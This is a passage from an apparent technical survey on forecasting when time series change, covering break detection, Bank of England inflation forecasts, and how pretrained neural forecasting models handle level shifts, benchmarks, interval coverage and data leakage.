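### Deciding too early

Castle and colleagues did the inflation exercise when they already knew that inflation had surged. They followed the data month by month but made some choices by judgment. They placed the second break in August 2021 after looking at a graph, and they accepted the last break after one large error instead of two.

One forecast error isn't enough to tell an outlier, which should be ignored, from a break, which calls for a correction. If the latest value in the running example is 5 too high because of a measurement error, the old model's next forecast is 4 too high. Adding the latest forecast error to that forecast makes it 9 too high, because the corrected forecast puts a weight of 1.8 on the latest value.

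Waiting for a second error helps, but how much depends on autocorrelation. If errors were independent and normally distributed, two in a row would fall outside the 99% range on the same side only about once in 20,000 months. But with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.8, an error outside the range would be followed by another outside it on the same side about a third of the time. The model used for UK prices had autocorrelated errors in the paper's own tests, so false alarms may be more common than the test's nominal rate.

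Two errors may also be too few to identify the shape of the new trend. The error in April 2021 was 0.7% of the price level, compared with about 0.2% for the model's ordinary errors. A logarithmic trend fitted to that one error adds 2.3% to the price level by December, while a straight-line trend adds 6.3%. In May, the two trends differ by only 0.3%, which is less than the uncertainty in comparing two noisy months.

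Castle and colleagues estimate that a forecast based on one large error has a mean squared error about equal to the ordinary noise variance. Their estimate leaves out the noise in that error. A logarithmic trend multiplies this noise by log 3/log 2, or about 1.6, in the next forecast, which raises the mean squared error to about 3.5 times the noise variance. In a forecast a year ahead, the trend multiplies the noise by nearly four.

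Their simulations show that large breaks are easy to detect. If the slope changes by at least four standard deviations of the noise, the first error is significant at the 1% level more than 90% of the time. For a change of two standard deviations, the second error is usually enough to detect it. If there was no break, adding a new straight trend increases the forecast error, particularly when the forecaster estimates the trend from one observation, though they describe the increase as small. They suggest averaging the forecasts from straight and logarithmic trends when the shape is uncertain.

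Information from another series can help the forecaster act sooner. Castle's conference discussion *Forecast Accuracy and Efficiency at the Bank of England* (2025) gives an example using a weekly measure of UK economic activity in 2020. An AR(1) had a typical one-step error of 4.2. Detecting breaks in the activity series reduced the error to 3.6, and using breaks detected in Covid case numbers reduced it to 2.6. Case numbers were useful because rising infections led to restrictions and more cautious behaviour, which reduced activity.

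### Forecasts that return to a target

A central bank has reasons not to adjust its published forecasts in response to every recent error. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets policy to bring inflation to 2%, as the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) explains. If the committee expects its decisions to succeed, its forecast should eventually return to the target. Publishing a forecast far above 2% could also lead firms and workers to expect higher inflation, and so to raise prices and seek higher wages. Castle quotes two Bank economists who suggest that the committee may have unspoken limits on how far its medium-term forecasts depart from the target.

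Such forecasts have a built-in mean, so they adapt slowly if inflation stays away from the target. On a graph, successive forecasts that all point back to 2% look like the spines of a hedgehog. This causes few problems in calm periods. In *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, Kanngiesser and Willems found the Bank's inflation forecasts unbiased overall. Castle points out that the average error was much larger than the median error, because the forecasts failed badly in a few periods of sudden change.

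Castle proposes running adaptive models alongside the official forecast as an early-warning system. INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* likewise presents the trend-break procedure as a supplement to the Bank's models. The committee could then compare two forecasts, one that assumes its policy will work and one that extends the latest trend, and look for the cause when they diverge.

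## Neural and pretrained forecasting models on changing series

Most of the methods described so far learn only from the record of the series they forecast, which may be short and contain few breaks. Since 2023, researchers have also trained large neural networks on many thousands of series, from electricity demand to shop sales. A forecaster can apply one of these pretrained models to a new series without estimating anything. The training data can contain far more breaks than any single record. But the new series must still continue as similar stretches did in the training data, which is a different kind of constancy from stationarity.

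### Forecasting without re-estimation

The forecaster gives the model a window of recent values, often several hundred or more, and the model returns forecasts, usually as a set of quantiles. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its weights on past values depend on the window. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain this by comparing an autoregression with attention, the mechanism at the core of many pretrained models. For one series and a window of p values, the simplest attention forecast has the form

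a₁v(Yₙ) + a₂v(Yₙ₋₁) + … + aₚv(Yₙ₋ₚ₊₁).

The learned function v is the same at every lag. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the model recalculates them for each window. With the same parameters, it can therefore put most of the weight on the value 24 hours earlier if the window has a daily cycle, and on the latest values if it has a trend.

Training minimises the average forecast error over the collection of series. With squared errors, the ideal forecast is the average continuation of the training windows that resemble the new one. Suppose the latest value in the running example is 60, and that three-quarters of the similar training windows come from series with the same process and a quarter from random walks. The forecast for the next step is then 0.75 × 58 + 0.25 × 60 = 58.5. Ten steps ahead it is 53.3, while the correct forecast is 51.1. A longer window would make the two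 kinds of series easier to tell apart.

Pretraining has an advantage when the record is short. In the earlier example of a random constant plus noise, the constant has mean 50 and variance 16, and the noise has variance 9. After a single value of 60, the best forecast is 50 + 0.64 × 10 = 56.4. This forecast depends on the constant's mean and variance, which a model can learn from a large collection of similar records but never from just one.

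A zero-shot model's parameters summarise how its training series behaved, so they become outdated if similar windows start to have different continuations. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of how to choose the size of cloud servers, argues that such a model has "no fitted parameters to become stale" when a workload changes, but this is true only in the sense that no parameters were fitted to the workload itself. No general theory guarantees that the window is enough. Some theoretical work describes learning from a window as Bayesian updating, but Chen and Wang point out that it relies on specific assumptions about the mix of tasks and the dependence between examples. A forecaster's window is a single dependent path, and often a non-stationary one.

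### Series unlike the training data

Two experiments show how much these models depend on training series that resemble the ones they forecast. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on artificial series and tested them on real ones from the M4 forecasting competition. The hourly M4 series had strong daily cycles, with a median seasonal strength of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median for the training series was 0.03. On the hourly series, the networks' error was 2.4 to 5.4 times that of a rule that repeats the value from 24 hours earlier. Adding daily and weekly cycles to the same training series cut the error by 43% to 62%, but the simple rule still did better.

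In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) Google's pretrained model TimesFM on two years of daily electricity use from one home. Its average error was 4.49, compared with 4.28 for a network with only 49,500 parameters that they trained from scratch. The difference is small and comes from a single household, so it doesn't show which approach is better in general.

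Both experiments test unfamiliar series, not change over time. The new series differed from the training data from the start.

### Normalising the input window

Training series come in different units and sizes, so many pretrained models put every window on a common scale. They subtract the window's mean m, divide by its standard deviation s, and reverse both steps at the end:

forecast = m + s × g((window − m)/s),

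where g is the network. If every value in the window rises by b, then m also rises by b, while s and the input to g stay the same. The forecast therefore rises by exactly b. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove this property and the corresponding one for changes of scale. They also confirmed, apart from small rounding errors, that it holds for the released versions of TimesFM 2.5 and Amazon's Chronos-2.

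A past location shift therefore does no harm once the whole window comes after it. If the mean in the running example moves from 50 to 60, a normalising model raises its forecasts by 10 at every horizon, while the AR(1) with the old mean continues to forecast too low.

The result is less clear when the window contains both levels. Suppose the last 20 of 100 values come after the shift. The window's mean is then about 52 and its standard deviation about 6.4, so the new level is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Whether the forecast stays there or returns to 52 depends on what usually followed such stretches in the training data. Accuracy also depends on which values are used for normalising. In the hourly experiment, Sprangers and colleagues first scaled each series by its whole history, although the network used only the last 48 values. Scaling by those 48 values instead reduced the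 error by 11% to 65%.

Normalisation can't predict a new shift, because neither m nor s contains any information about it. When training the family of pretrained models reported in *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) therefore scale the future values by the mean and standard deviation at the forecast origin, so the network itself has to predict any change in level or spread.

It can do so only from signs in the window or from other information, such as a shop's planned promotions. In one test, Meyer, Sole and colleagues gave their model a drugstore chain's planned promotions, holidays and opening days, which cut the error of its daily sales forecasts by 43%. Across 30 tasks with information about the future, however, using that information improved the forecasts in 19 and made them worse in 11.

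Normalisation doesn't remove changes in the pattern either. Bishi and colleagues compared forecasts under different conditions, such as weekdays and weekends, in three road traffic datasets. In seven of nine comparisons, the error stayed the same or fell when conditions changed. But on San Diego's roads, errors were up to 29% larger on weekends than on weekdays, even though this shift was the smallest of the three in that dataset by a standard measure of distance between distributions. One likely reason is that the input window of 512 quarter-hours covers just over five days, so on a Saturday afternoon it contains no earlier weekend. Unlike a structural break, though, the change from weekdays to weekends is regular and known in advance.

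Another approach builds differencing into the network. In *GatedLinear*, Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) combine three simple forecasts, one of which adds predicted changes to the latest value. As with the differenced models of the previous section, a past shift then causes no lasting bias. They tested the method only on standard benchmarks, which do not isolate level shifts.

### A controlled level shift

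Sprangers and colleagues tested the effect of a location shift directly. They generated sets of 300 artificial monthly series with 144 observations each, then made copies that were identical except for one lasting jump in level. The jump was three times the median standard deviation of the series. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month of the last observed year.
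- AutoETS chooses and fits an exponential smoothing model to the whole record.
- NHITS is a neural network, which here used only the latest 18 values.

The first row of the table gives each method's error without a shift, divided by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast within the record. The other rows show how much the shift added to this error.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
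|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast origin | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | +0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months after | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

Each method's errors depended on which part of the history it used. Seasonal Naive uses only the last year of data, so older shifts add no error. It forecasts 12 of the 18 months from values at the old level when the shift comes six months before the origin, and 17 when it comes one month before. The added errors, 1.14 and 1.62, are almost exactly in the ratio 12 to 17.

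NHITS was the most accurate method without a shift, and shifts well outside its window hardly affected it, but it adapted poorly to a recent shift. A shift six months after the forecast origin affects only 12 of the 18 forecast months and added 1.33 to its error, so ignoring a shift for all 18 months would add about 2.0. When NHITS had six observations at the new level, the shift still added 1.39, so NHITS corrected for only about 30% of it. By the same calculation, AutoETS corrected for more than 90%, but it lost a little accuracy after older shifts, probably because one large jump in the record affects how strongly the fitted model reacts to new values.

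All three methods failed when the shift came after the forecast origin, with total errors between 2.0 and 2.2.

This is the clearest test of change over time among these studies, because the two versions of each series differ only in the shift. However, the neural networks were small, with 156,000 to 191,000 parameters. Chronos-2 has about 700 times as many and can use up to 8,192 past values. Sprangers and colleagues leave large pretrained models to future work. Some of those models have had more chance to learn about shifts. For example, TimesFM's training data include artificial series with sudden steps.

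Large models can also forecast worse when given too much history. The 102-million-parameter model t0-alpha usually forecast better with a longer window. But for daily COVID deaths, Meyer, Sole and colleagues found that its error was 22% lower with the last 64 values than with all 182, because the early months of the pandemic were misleading.

### Benchmark standings in 2026

Researchers usually compare pretrained models on large collections of tasks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 23 datasets, and fev-bench has 100, many of which include several related series. A newer benchmark, TIME, has 98 tasks from 50 datasets chosen from outside the public training collections. All three score the whole forecast distribution, not just its centre. The table shows results that Meyer, Sole and colleagues reported in September 2026, with each error given as a percentage of the Seasonal Naive error.

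| Model | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | 45.6 | 51.3 | 53.6 |
| t0-beta | 47.4 | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| Toto-2.0 (2.5 billion parameters) | 47.6 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 55.6 |

TimesFM-3.0 led all three benchmarks, but the leading models were close together and far ahead of older methods. In results from July 2026, Chen and Wang report GIFT-Eval scores of 91.2 for an automatically chosen ARIMA model and 81.6 for N-BEATS, a neural network without this kind of pretraining.

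These benchmarks are strong evidence that pretrained models can forecast unfamiliar series well, but they don't isolate the effect of change over time. The overall score averages any test periods that contain breaks with many that don't. TIME compares series that an ADF test classifies as stationary with the others, and Meyer, Sole and colleagues found that t0-alpha's relative accuracy didn't differ between the two groups. But a series classified as stationary can still shift after the forecast origin.

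### Accuracy and interval coverage on new data

A model can forecast the centre of the distribution well and still give intervals that are much too narrow. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested six pretrained models on three series. Two were newly collected: hourly electricity load in Poland in 2024–25 and per-second vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction. The third was an existing series of prices from 1993 to 2025 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

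For Polish electricity, the best models had errors of about 4% over 12 hours and 6.4% over four weeks. An ARIMA model had errors of 14% and 19%, but its form was fixed, and a better-chosen seasonal model might have come closer. For the share price one day ahead, a random walk with drift was as good as any pretrained model, with an error of 0.8%. A year ahead, the best pretrained model had an error of 8.3%, against 9.7% for both ARIMA and the random walk.

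The intervals were less reliable. When forecasting traffic 30 minutes ahead, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only 7% of outcomes, and Moirai-2.0's contained 24%. Coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex, a recurrent network, stayed within six percentage points of the target at every horizon. For electricity, Sundial's intervals contained only about 35% of outcomes, although its short-range forecasts were among the most accurate.

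The traffic record lasts about two hours and provides only two test periods at the longest horizon, so those figures could easily change with more data. The study again tests unfamiliar series, and Michael and colleagues leave changing relationships to future work. Adaptive conformal intervals could correct some of this overconfidence, but only after enough outcomes have fallen outside them.

### Leakage between training and test periods

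A test can make a pretrained model look better prepared for change than it is, most obviously when the test data also appear in the training data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets used by 22 pretrained models. Of 401 datasets, only 6% had never been used to train any of them. One set of Australian electricity data, for example, was used to train some models and to test others on supposedly unseen data. Such overlaps are hard to find because the same data appear under different names and in different versions.

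A test on a new series can still be flawed, because a break often affects many related series at once. A model trained on some of those series during the test period already has information about the break. In an experiment with public transport in Madrid, researchers withheld the metro series from training and then forecast it. The average error was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when those series continued through it.

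Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested the same idea on the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small network on seven share indices and some unrelated series, but not on the S&P 500. In one version of the training data, the indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran to December 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error in forecasting the S&P 500 was 217 points with the first version and 190 with the second. For the rest of the test period, the errors were nearly equal. The extended indices contributed only about 1,600 of the 205,000 training observations. The advantage was modest and appeared in eight of ten runs, so the size of the effect in large pretrained models remains uncertain.

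This kind of leakage matters most for judging forecasts when a series changes, because it reduces the errors at the break. Machine-learning methods that used only data up to December 2020 missed the US inflation surge of 2021. A pretrained model whose training data included other countries' inflation in 2021 might appear to predict it. New datasets don't rule this out, because related series in a model's training data may cover the same events as the datasets in TIME, which run from 2020 to 2025.

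Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues propose that every test observation come after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. The forecasts would then be made under the same uncertainty as real ones. But researchers couldn't test how well the models handle a break until one occurred.
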